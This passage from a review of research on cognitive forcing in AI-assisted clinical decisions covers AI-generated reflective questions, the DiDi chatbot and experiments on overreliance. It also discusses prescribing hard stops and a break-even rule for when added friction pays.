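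The question is easy to misread. If *f*(*x*) is the predicted success of surgery for a patient with data *x*, the program looks for similar data *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) is very different. This shows what the system would predict for a slightly different patient, not what would happen to this patient if someone persuaded him that he would recover. People who expect to recover may do better because they are less ill to begin with, in which case encouragement would raise the prediction without making surgery more likely to succeed. A clinician who missed this distinction could trust the system too much because of a question meant to make her more critical of it.

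Some suggested changes are impossible, such as making the patient younger. Fischer and colleagues accept such suggestions because even an impossible change can show which factors and thresholds influence the system.

The prototype has four other questions:

- whether the patient's age matters, since at 47 he is close to a warning threshold of 50
- when and where on the spine he had earlier surgery, which reduces the effect of a new operation by 15–25%
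- how confident the clinician is, shown next to the system's confidence in its own prediction (42.58% in the example)
- whether the prediction changes the clinician's initial judgement, and if so why

The last question uses no patient data and depends on the clinician having made an initial judgement. If the bar charts appeared as soon as she opened the case, she may not have made one, so the question would work better in a system that made her decide first.

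Most of the other questions come with a fact about the patient or the model. If these questions help, the benefit may come from the fact rather than the question. The facts may be familiar to experienced clinicians, and spine specialists who saw the prototype said they already considered some of these factors.

### Letting a language model write the question

The researchers had to define the prototype's five questions in advance. To make the method more flexible, Fischer and colleagues now have a language model write questions from an explanation of the prediction.

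They produce the explanation with LIME, a method for estimating how much each factor contributed to a prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the prediction system on each. It then fits a simple formula that approximates the system's behaviour for patients like this one:

prediction ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a factor, such as previous surgery, and its weight *w* shows how strongly it raises or lowers the prediction. This gives one list of factors for the recommended treatment and another against it.

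The software inserts both lists into a prompt. One version of the prompt instructs the language model to write a concise question about why the clinician would choose this treatment despite the reasons against it. In the published example, the question is why the clinician would favour conservative care given concerns about the patient's expected recovery, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions. This question is easier to read than a table of weights, and it concerns a specific patient.

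A few of the generated questions mentioned variables that were not in the data, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician might waste time looking for the value, or wrongly assume that the system had taken it into account. Fischer and colleagues suggest letting the model look up relevant medical knowledge before it writes the questions. A simpler safeguard would be to discard any question that mentions a factor missing from LIME's lists.

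That filter would also discard some good questions, including the ones Haselager and colleagues wanted about missing evidence. LIME can list only factors that the prediction system uses. If the system has no data on a patient's leg pain, LIME cannot show that the system should have considered the pain. Questions built this way are therefore best suited to cases where the system has the right facts but gives them the wrong weight.

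A question can also push the clinician towards a worse decision. Asking why she would choose a treatment "despite" three concerns is an argument against that treatment, even if it is the right one. In their 2025 paper, Fischer and colleagues warned about leading questions. They also advised against using language models to write the questions, because the results might be irrelevant or unreliable, and preferred questions that designers developed with clinical experts. The new method gives the model a list of factors, but as the haemoglobin example shows, the model does not always keep to it.

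### Questions in a conversation

The back-pain system shows a question beside its prediction. It is not meant to be a chatbot, although Fischer's poster *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (2026) suggests it could ask a follow-up question. The poster also raises the unsolved problem of how to generate good questions when the advice comes from a general chatbot, without a fixed set of inputs or an explanation to draw on.

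*Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis* (Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues, 2026), from a group based mainly at the University of Siena, describes DiDi, a prototype chatbot that asks its questions in conversation and is designed to avoid simply agreeing with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. DiDi runs on GPT-4o and searches the patient's documents and a collection of medical guidelines for passages relevant to the conversation. It begins by asking the doctor for a working diagnosis and a confidence rating from 1 to 10, so she has to decide what she thinks before they discuss the case.

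DiDi can then take one of three roles. The doctor can request one, and the software also classifies each message to choose which role should respond:

- The framework coach responds to uncertainty. It takes the doctor through gathering facts, forming hypotheses and testing them, and asks for evidence if she jumps to a conclusion.
- The Socratic guide responds to a request for analysis. Its instructions allow only questions, which should make the doctor explain how the disease would produce the patient's symptoms.
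- The red-team partner responds to a firm conclusion. It searches the documents for contradictions and presents an alternative.

In one example, a doctor was completely certain that an injury at home had caused a patient's haematoma, a collection of blood under the skin. ChatGPT called the diagnosis very solid. DiDi asked how a simple injury would explain such severe bleeding, and pointed out that the patient was taking aspirin and had recently had surgery at the same site. To answer DiDi's question, the doctor has to account for findings that her diagnosis does not explain, as with the useful question in the invented kidney-stone case.

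DiDi sometimes gives its own judgment as well as asking questions. In another case, a doctor suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the peripheral nerves that usually causes weakness on both sides of the body. The patient had paralysis in one leg and a reflex that indicates damage to the brain or spinal cord. The main text has a short version of the conversation, in which DiDi asks whether each finding fits the diagnosis. In the full transcript, DiDi first asks about other neurological signs, and when the doctor describes them, it tells her that Guillain-Barré is now much less likely.

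DiDi's early question drew out the decisive findings, but it was partly a request for information that the doctor had and the software lacked. The software then drew the conclusion itself. The exchange may well have improved the diagnosis, but it is not good evidence that Socratic questions led the doctor to find her own mistake.

Later the doctor mentioned that the patient had long worked as a mechanic and asked whether this could be relevant. DiDi reported a strong link between industrial solvents and this kind of nerve damage, which it said supported a diagnosis of toxic damage to the spinal cord. Guiducci and colleagues present this as the work of the red-team partner, but DiDi was supporting the doctor's idea rather than challenging it. The doctor thanked DiDi, and neither questioned the new diagnosis before the conversation ended.

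## What experiments show about asking questions

Researchers have tested questions about AI advice much less than checklists or having people decide before they see the advice. The studies with clinicians are small, and none included planted errors in the AI's advice. The largest experiment with planted errors used writing tasks and participants from many occupations.

### What spine specialists thought of the questions

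Fischer and colleagues showed their back-pain prototype to six spine specialists and interviewed them about it. The specialists knew the tool that the prototype copies, so only the questions were new to them. They generally did not think the questions would help them reflect on their decisions. They routinely considered some of the factors in the questions, such as earlier operations, and thought others, such as the patient's age, less important.

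They did see some uses for questions. A question could remind a clinician to check something when she was less focused, such as at the end of the day. It could start a conversation with the patient or draw attention to a treatment other than the one with the best prediction. Questions could also help novices understand how the tool works, so they would not simply follow it.

According to the specialists, a question is more effective if:

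- it fits the context
- it concerns a factor that clinicians do not already consider routinely
- the clinician can answer it and act on the answer
- it comes at the right time
- it is not too demanding

Software that builds questions from a prediction tool's inputs will rarely raise unfamiliar factors, because the tool's designers probably chose inputs that specialists already thought important. A factor that is routine for a surgeon may be new to a trainee, so the same questions are unlikely to suit both.

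These interviews collected opinions and did not test whether the questions changed anyone's choice of treatment. Such opinions could overstate or understate how useful the questions are. Interviews about the SLOW checklist were more encouraging than its effect on accuracy. The spine specialists may have underrated reminders, since people are often unaware of what they overlook.

### The Siena pilot

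Guiducci and colleagues tested DiDi, their questioning chatbot, with senior clinicians at a surgical centre in Arezzo, Italy. They wanted to find out whether the system was feasible and whether clinicians would engage with its challenges. They chose ambiguous cases with conflicting evidence, where they expected ordinary chatbots to fail. They did not randomise participants or measure diagnostic accuracy.

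In the haematoma case, ChatGPT endorsed the doctor's diagnosis and DiDi questioned it. The published conversation with DiDi ends with that question, so it does not show how the doctor answered or whether she changed her mind. Guiducci and colleagues call her diagnosis a potential error but do not establish what caused the bleeding.

The comparison also cannot show that asking questions made the difference. DiDi had instructions to challenge confident diagnoses, searched the patient's documents and had access to the last ten turns of the conversation, while the researchers started a new ChatGPT session for every prompt. ChatGPT might have raised the same objection if told to look for contradictions.

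In the longer case, about the patient with a paralysed leg, the researchers' account does not always match the transcript. They write that DiDi refused to validate a diagnosis based on Wikipedia, and present this as a sign that it can maintain its position. In the transcript, however, the doctor says she would not rely on Wikipedia, and DiDi agrees.

DiDi also addresses a different problem from overreliance, because its questions are about a diagnosis the doctor proposed rather than one the AI proposed. The researchers plan a randomised trial comparing the accuracy of doctors with and without DiDi on complex cases. They will also look at how many hypotheses doctors consider and how often they revise them when the evidence conflicts. Since DiDi supplies information as well as questions, a benefit in that trial would not show which of the two had helped.

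### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions on people who were reviewing flawed AI output. They recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States and gave each five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan of up to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

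Participants first rated how ready the output was to use. They then went through one of four procedures:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** They picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What if (50 people):** They picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the questions about assumptions and then the "what if" questions.
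- **No questions (60 people):** They clicked a button to proceed.

Finally, everyone rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a response as overreliance if the participant accepted a flawed plan or draft without noticing the error.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group, a statistically significant difference (P = .008). But neither group differed reliably from the people who answered no questions. The experiment therefore suggests that questions about assumptions lead to less overreliance than "what if" questions, but it doesn't establish that either kind works better than no questions. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that questions about assumptions were the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

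The difference was also modest. The researchers report its size as Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one) and in a comparison like this is

*V* = √(χ²/*N*),

where χ² is the test statistic and *N* is the number of observations. They give χ² as 10.25 and *V* as 0.19, which corresponds to a difference of at most about 19 percentage points. Those figures imply that *N* was about 285, which is the 95 people in the two groups multiplied by the three flawed tasks. The test thus treated three answers from the same person as if they came from three people. A careful reader is likely to catch more than one error, so the evidence is weaker than the P value suggests.

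A statistical model in an appendix does allow for repeated answers from the same person, but its ranking of the groups is the reverse of that in the main results. Its estimates of accuracy across all five tasks are 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group given both sets of questions, 52% for the group given no questions and 58% for the "what if" group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent.

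The most likely explanation is that the model predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. Its ranking is the exact reverse of the original, and it shows the flawed tasks as easier than the sound ones, although participants found them harder. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for people who answered no questions, a considerable benefit. However, the paper gives two P values for that comparison, .002 and .33. The higher one includes a correction for multiple comparisons, but correcting for all six possible comparisons would raise .002 to about .01 at most. Until the researchers clear this up, we can't tell from the model whether the questions helped.

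Questions did not reliably increase the overall mental effort people reported (P = .39 across the four groups). People found the questions about assumptions less demanding than both sets together, perhaps because they could choose an assumption from a list.

The abstract also states that people found "what if" questions more helpful than questions about assumptions, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated both sets together as more helpful than either set alone, even though the combination did not reliably reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each kind of question, six preferred the questions about assumptions and four preferred the "what if" questions.

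One interviewee had skimmed a draft and did not know how to begin checking it. The question about assumptions led the interviewee back to one step of the plan, which relied on information that was not in the source document. A clinician might similarly notice that an AI's treatment plan assumes normal kidney function in a patient whose kidneys nobody has tested.

The experiment cannot show that the questions did more than a pause would have, because people in the group without questions could proceed immediately. The assumptions group also received a list of possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step, and reading that list might have helped even without a question.

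### Explanations rephrased as questions

In an earlier experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help, some read an AI's explanation, and some saw the relevant information phrased as a question. Those who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. According to an MIT Media Lab project page, questions also made people more inclined to check the information against other sources.

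Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes one of the statements, which argued that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing. Half the participants thought it was logical. When the AI instead asked whether one aggressive player meant that anyone who played would be aggressive, 70% spotted the faulty generalisation. A 20-point gain would be substantial, but this is a magazine's account of a single statement, which may not be typical.

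The AI in this experiment was always right, so every question about a flawed statement pointed to an actual flaw. The question about video games almost states the answer. Danry and colleagues therefore provide evidence that people make better use of a correct hint when it is phrased as a question. They did not test what happens when the AI is wrong, and a question that hints at a flaw in sound reasoning might be just as persuasive.

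Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, cites the experiment to support showing questions beside an AI's output. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

Later experiments have tested related ideas without repeating this experiment. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) measured how engaged people were when they made decisions without AI, with plain AI advice and with one of several aids. Engagement rose significantly when people could enter their own thinking (P = .006) and when they saw their performance compared with the AI's (P = .009). The result for AI-written questions was borderline, and higher engagement would not by itself show that people reject more wrong advice.

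*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news was true, first alone and then with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot asked guided questions tended to be more accurate before receiving its help (*r* = 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate (*r* = −0.31). These correlations come from only 48 people and do not show that the questions improved judgement, since people who were already good at spotting false news may have talked to the chatbot in a way that prompted more questions. According to the paper, the dialogues built no lasting skill at telling true news from false.

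### Socratic tutors for students

Trials with students usually test whether an AI tutor helps them learn. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), researchers randomised third-year medical students in Guangzhou, China, to practise with either a team of AI agents that supported their learning or a structured alternative. Each student interviewed two simulated patients for practice and a third as an examination. The main outcome was the examination score, and diagnostic accuracy was one of several secondary outcomes.

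*Structuring versus Problematizing* (2026) reports a trial comparing two styles of AI tutoring in diagnostic reasoning, with 63 students who had taken courses in pharmaceutical sciences. Structuring means breaking a task into manageable steps. Problematizing means drawing students' attention to difficulties they might otherwise overlook, which is closer to Socratic questioning. Every student had an AI tutor, so the trial cannot show whether either style is better than no tutor.

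Neither trial was designed to test whether students resist wrong AI advice. Students who know more about a disease might be better able to spot an AI's mistakes, but if they learned a great deal from an AI tutor, they might also come to trust AI too much.

A tutor also has an advantage over software in a clinic, because the designers of a teaching case know the correct diagnosis and the tutor can ask about exactly what the student has missed. Software that advises on a new patient may have missed the important finding too. Good results from a tutor would therefore not show that the same model could ask useful questions about its own mistakes.

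### Leading and mistaken questions

A specific question directs the clinician's attention to whatever the software treats as important. If the software is wrong about that, the question can lead her away from a correct decision. Some of the questions Fischer and colleagues generated with a language model mentioned laboratory values that were not in the data.

A question can also rest on a real finding that has been misinterpreted. In the case of the paralysed leg, DiDi called Guillain-Barré syndrome much less likely, partly because of an abnormal reflex. The doctor later wondered whether the reflex was left over from an old haemorrhage, and DiDi agreed that this was plausible. That made part of the case against Guillain-Barré, the doctor's first idea, much weaker, but neither of them reconsidered the diagnosis. It may still have been wrong, since complete paralysis of one leg also counted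 against it.

Questions can also be too vague to help. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes Socratic dialogues in which a teacher and a student discuss whether a statement is logical. The researchers used a language model to check the teacher's side for faults, including failing to ask for evidence. Another fault, which they call strategy fixation, is recommending general approaches, such as considering the broader context, without connecting them to the problem in the statement.

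Such a check could reject a question like "Have you considered the whole picture?" It would be less useful for catching medical mistakes, because a question that asks for evidence and refers to the patient's test results can still depend on a misreading of them.

Designers thus have to choose how specific to make a question. A question that points to a specific problem can help more when the software is right, but it can also mislead more when the software is wrong. A general question is safer, but clinicians can dismiss it as easily as the "sure?" in the SLOW checklist. Since a plain pause cannot mislead clinicians about the case, a question has to help often enough to make up for the times it misleads them.

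The tone of the questions matters too. *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance* (2026), an article on AI in medical education, warns that Socratic teaching can degrade into rapid-fire questioning that humiliates students. An AI tutor can question them in private, and good AI dialogue may make them less anxious about being judged. But a clinician who feels tested by software might focus on giving an acceptable answer and think less about the patient.

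### Comparing a question with a pause

Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, proposed that questions would help physicians doubt a machine's recommendation where necessary while still using what it gets right. He presented this as a hypothesis. Testing it fairly against a pause would require:

- clinicians making decisions in their own field
- the same AI advice in every group, correct in some cases and wrong in others
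- an equal delay, with and without a question
- separate counts of overreliance and underreliance

If the comparison group doesn't have an equal delay, any benefit from asking questions might come from the extra time. A question that made clinicians reject more advice of every kind could also look like a success if the experiment didn't count rejections of correct and incorrect advice separately.

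*Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a way to equalise the delay between groups in an experiment on access to generative AI. One group can use the AI only after showing signs of engaging with the task. The other waits for a comparable time, whatever they do while waiting. If the first group does better, the benefit probably comes from the engagement, not the wait.

A trial of questions could adapt this design. The researchers would record how long each clinician spent on a question and make a clinician in the pause group wait as long on the same case. They would also need a third group that saw the information in the question as a plain statement. In the invented kidney-stone case, the statement would be that a stone does not explain the low blood pressure. If the statement worked as well as the question, the benefit would come from the information.

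None of the main studies of questions meets all these requirements.

| Study | Participants | Planted errors in AI output | Comparison with an equal pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 6 spine specialists | No | No |
| Guiducci and colleagues | Senior clinicians | No | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 people from many occupations | Yes | No |
| Danry and colleagues | 204 laypeople | No | No |

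In diagnosis, structured reflection helped doctors more than instructions to slow down did. This is the best reason to expect questions to add something, but the results come from separate experiments with different doctors and cases, and the doctors had no AI advice to resist.

A trial could also examine how clinicians reach their decisions. Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, argue that the final answer does not show whether someone weighed the options or examined their assumptions. They propose a questionnaire with statements such as "The DSS [decision-support system] helped me to compare and contrast different options". They adapted the statements from existing questionnaires, mostly in education and healthcare, and have not yet validated the new one.

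They suggest that such a questionnaire could measure overreliance indirectly. That would be risky, because people can value an aid that does not protect them. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants rated the combination of questions most helpful, but it did not reliably reduce overreliance. A questionnaire could help explain a trial's results, but researchers would still need to count how often clinicians accepted wrong advice.

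Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose clinicians follow 50% of wrong advice after a pause, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with a question. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each group would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384.

Judgements by the same clinician are not independent. If each clinician sees six cases with wrong advice, and the correlation between her judgements is 0.2, the number of judgements needed in each group doubles to 768, because 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. Each group would then need 128 clinicians, so a trial comparing a question, a pause and a plain statement would need 384. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had 44 participants in total. Detecting a much larger fall, from 50% to 30%, would still take about 30 clinicians per group.

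## What friction costs, who benefits and when it is worth having

Software that makes a clinician stop and think usually does so whether the AI's advice is right or wrong. The interruption may prevent a mistake when the advice is wrong, but when the advice is right, the clinician loses time and may talk herself out of a correct decision. If she sees the same interruption many times a day, she may also resent it or stop noticing it.

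### Time and annoyance

The time added varies widely between designs. A 30-second wait on each image would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 images. The SLOW checklist added only about 11 seconds per case, and the veterinary radiologists who decided first were no slower than the others.

Cognitive forcing may be most useful where people have the least time for it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared participants with and without time pressure. Those under pressure were quickest when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, but they also followed more wrong advice than when it was presented in other ways. The researchers did not see this pattern in participants without time pressure. If doctors behave the same way, a doctor in a crowded emergency department needs a pause more than a colleague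 in a quiet clinic, but has less time for one.

Users' dislike of friction is harder to measure. After each block of questions in the 2021 food-substitution experiment, participants rated the system they had used from 1 to 5. They rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant. They did not find the task harder.

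Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the designs that best reduce overreliance are the ones people like least. They point out that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. That correlation is weak evidence about the designs, because a trusting person would probably follow more wrong advice with any of them. Ratings from a 15-minute experiment are also a poor guide to how a doctor would feel about the same pause after a month. Still, the researchers' worry is reasonable, because a system with forcing functions can't help people who resist using it.

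### Hard stops and alert fatigue

Hospital prescribing systems have long interrupted doctors with warnings about dangerous doses and drug interactions. Doctors who see too many of these warnings tend to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, extensive research has found that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they consider clinically unimportant.

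One response is a hard stop, an alert that the clinician cannot simply dismiss. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a nearly hard stop at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert essentially blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause severe bleeding. The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or the milder warning already in use.

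The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these triggered an alert, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The researchers wanted clinicians not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians held off after 57.2% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the milder warnings.

After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

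The four delays amount to more than one for every 86 hard stops, because the hard-stop group saw only some of the 342 alerts. The measure of success hid the problem because it counted giving up a necessary order as a good response.

Removing concentrated potassium from a ward is a safe hard stop because nobody there needs to inject it. The drug combination in Philadelphia was usually wrong but occasionally right, and the software made it too difficult to prescribe in those exceptional cases. AI advice is also sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a forcing function for it should let clinicians proceed once they have completed the required step.

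Clinicians who override an alert sometimes have sensible reasons to wait before acting on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Primary care clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts, most often saying that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient.

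Acceptance was just as hard to interpret. Clinicians signed only about a third of the prescriptions they accepted after the software had preselected them. Clinicians later cancelled eight prescriptions as errors, four of them after the patient pointed out the mistake. Override and acceptance rates therefore cannot show whether an alert improves care unless someone also checks which decisions were right.

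The wider research on prescribing alerts is not strong enough to fill this gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies. Only 13 were randomised trials, and only two of those concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against biased recruitment. Most of the other studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and few allowed for seasonal changes.

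### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing functions might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking hard. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split participants at the median score. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition: plain explanations | High: forcing designs | Low need for cognition: plain explanations | Low: forcing designs |
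|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI named | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

People high in the trait gave the full right answer 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. In the other half, the rise from 3% to 6% could be chance. But both halves became much better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

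The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing benefits people high in need for cognition more, but their evidence for this is weak. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another without the groups really differing. The high group gained 9 points and the low group 3, but judging from the published standard errors, that 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could easily be zero.

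Among people who saw plain explanations, those who enjoyed effortful thinking followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for those who enjoyed it less. The second group more often made a different mistake, and the two groups removed the right ingredient about equally rarely.

People high in the trait also disliked forcing. They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.44 with forcing and 3.75 without it, and their trust at 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 without it. Neither rating changed reliably among people low in the trait. Clinicians who benefit from forcing might therefore be the first to switch it off if a hospital let them.

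Later studies have given mixed results on whether the trait matters:

- Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge loan applications with various kinds of AI explanation. People high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. The study did not set out to test forcing functions.
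- Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, found that people who overrelied were lower in the trait in an experiment with 147 participants. In a larger one with 526, the difference was not statistically significant.
- Vejandla's forcing functions, which did not reduce bias overall, did particularly little for people low in the trait.

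In the larger of their two experiments, Swaroop and colleagues found a clearer link between overreliance and actively open-minded thinking, a measure of how willing someone is to consider different opinions. People who overrelied scored lower on this measure.

Need for cognition seems to affect whether people ask for advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people a button that revealed the AI's recommendation. People high in the trait clicked it 52% of the time, and people low in it 21%. Offering advice only on request prevents overreliance in someone who rarely clicks, but she also misses advice that would have corrected her mistakes.

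All these results come from members of the public, so they do not justify giving doctors a personality questionnaire and assigning them different software based on their answers.

### A break-even rule

Whether friction is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose its advice is right in a share *p* of cases, and that friction raises the clinician's accuracy by *g* when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the advice is right. Friction then prevents an average of (1 − *p*)*g* errors per case and causes an average of *pl*.

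These errors may not be equally harmful. If missing an AI error does *k* times as much harm as rejecting good advice, friction pays, before any cost in time, when

(1 − *p*)*kg* > *pl*.

Rearranging this gives the AI accuracy below which friction pays:

*p* < *kg* / (*kg* + *l*).

For example, in the 2021 averages for the choice of ingredient to remove, *g* is 19 points (8% to 27%) and *l* is about 5 points (72% to 67%). If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the break-even point is 19 / (19 + 5), or about 0.79. If a missed AI error is three times as harmful as the other kind, the break-even point rises to (3 × 19) / (3 × 19 + 5), or about 0.92.

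The AI in that experiment was right 75% of the time, which is close to the lower of these thresholds.

These thresholds are only an illustration, because the 5-point loss is inferred and may be noise. Changing it moves the break-even point a good deal:

| Loss on right advice | Break-even AI accuracy if errors are equally harmful | Break-even AI accuracy if a missed AI error is three times as harmful |
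|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 points | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 10 points | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The break-even point also depends on how accuracy is measured. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement ingredient, forcing raised accuracy on wrong advice by only 6 points and seems to have lowered it on right advice by nearly 5. Forcing then breaks even at an AI accuracy of about 56% if both kinds of error are equally harmful, and 79% if missed AI errors are three times as harmful. At the AI's actual accuracy of 75%, forcing did slightly more harm than good on this measure, unless missed AI errors matter more.

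A similar calculation for the veterinary radiologists is less favourable to friction. On findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer repeated its errors less often, by 4 percentage points, but rejected its correct answers more often, by 2 points. If both mistakes were equally harmful, deciding first would be worthwhile only if the AI were right less than about 67% of the time. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, so a missed AI error would have to be about eight times as harmful as a rejected correct answer to justify deciding first. These small differences could be due to chance, and the AI's accuracy on the selected findings may have differed from 94%.

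The benefit must also justify the added time. At 75% accuracy, the main 2021 figures imply one extra right decision for every 100. If each decision involved a 30-second wait, that improvement would take 50 minutes of waiting. If missed AI errors were three times as harmful, the same 50 minutes would bring a benefit equal to avoiding about ten ordinary errors, or roughly one for every five minutes. A hospital might well accept that delay for a cancer diagnosis but not for a minor rash.

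As AI becomes more accurate, adding friction to every case gets harder to justify. With the same gain and loss, if the AI is right 95% of the time, friction is worth having only if a missed error is more than five times as harmful as rejecting good advice. At 99%, a missed error would have to be more than 26 times as harmful.

The gain and loss from friction would probably also change with a more reliable model. Clinicians might check its advice less carefully, which would leave more overreliance for friction to correct. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so a pause might catch fewer of them. A hospital would need to measure the gain and loss again after changing its model.

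### Using friction only where it is likely to help

The rule applies to any group of cases, so friction can be worthwhile in some cases but not others. If an AI is right 95% of the time and software can pick out a fifth of cases that contains three fifths of its errors, the AI is right in 85% of the selected cases and 97.5% of the rest. If a missed AI error is three times as harmful and the break-even accuracy is 92%, friction is worthwhile only in the selected cases.

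The software needs some way to choose those cases. It could use:

- **Uncertainty.** The software interrupts when the AI has low confidence in its answer. This works only if low confidence is a good sign of error, and it misses the cases where the AI is confidently wrong.
- **Stakes.** The software interrupts when a mistake could do serious harm, as Penda's red alerts were meant to do. This raises *k*, although the AI may be no more likely to be wrong in those cases.
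- **Disagreement.** The software interrupts when the clinician's own answer differs from the AI's. She has to decide first in every case, which takes time, and the software stays silent when both make the same mistake.

Another possible trigger for friction is the user's trust in the AI. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed 30 synthetic patients, choosing from four possible diagnoses each time. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

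When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it was a good predictor of whether they would adopt its diagnosis. If the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. If the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the software give reasons why its answer might be wrong, but only when trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance at those moments among doctors and laypeople answering science questions. Giving such reasons every time generally helped less. The researchers suspect that people looked at the reasons less closely when they always appeared, which would be an early form of habituation.

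The pauses were tested only on laypeople. When people's trust in the AI was high, making them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did not noticeably improve decisions. The results suggest that a pause can help people question advice but does little to make them accept good advice they are inclined to reject.

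Each group had only 20 doctors, and the software depended on information it would seldom have in a clinic. Doctors rarely learn the right diagnosis straight after each decision, and few would agree to rate their trust after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's previous decisions and the AI's record, but their best method's estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.51) and often missed when trust was high or low.

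### Adapting to the person

Swaroop and colleagues adapted the support to how readily each person overrelied. Their participants played a doctor who had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible, solving a logic puzzle for each. To identify people who overrelied, the researchers planted wrong advice in a few puzzles. In the first experiment, two of these puzzles were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the half that overrelied more.

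In the second experiment, the software used two easy test puzzles to classify each person. It then gave those it classed as overreliers no advice when the AI was uncertain, and immediate advice on the other puzzles. They scored 3 points higher than the AI. Similar people scored 3 points lower than the AI when they always received immediate advice, and 10 points lower when they received a random mix of support.

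The personalised version did not help the other participants, who had resisted the planted errors. They scored about as well with any kind of support, and took longer with their personalised version (51 seconds per puzzle) than when every puzzle came with immediate advice (44 seconds). Across all participants, personalisation did not significantly improve accuracy.

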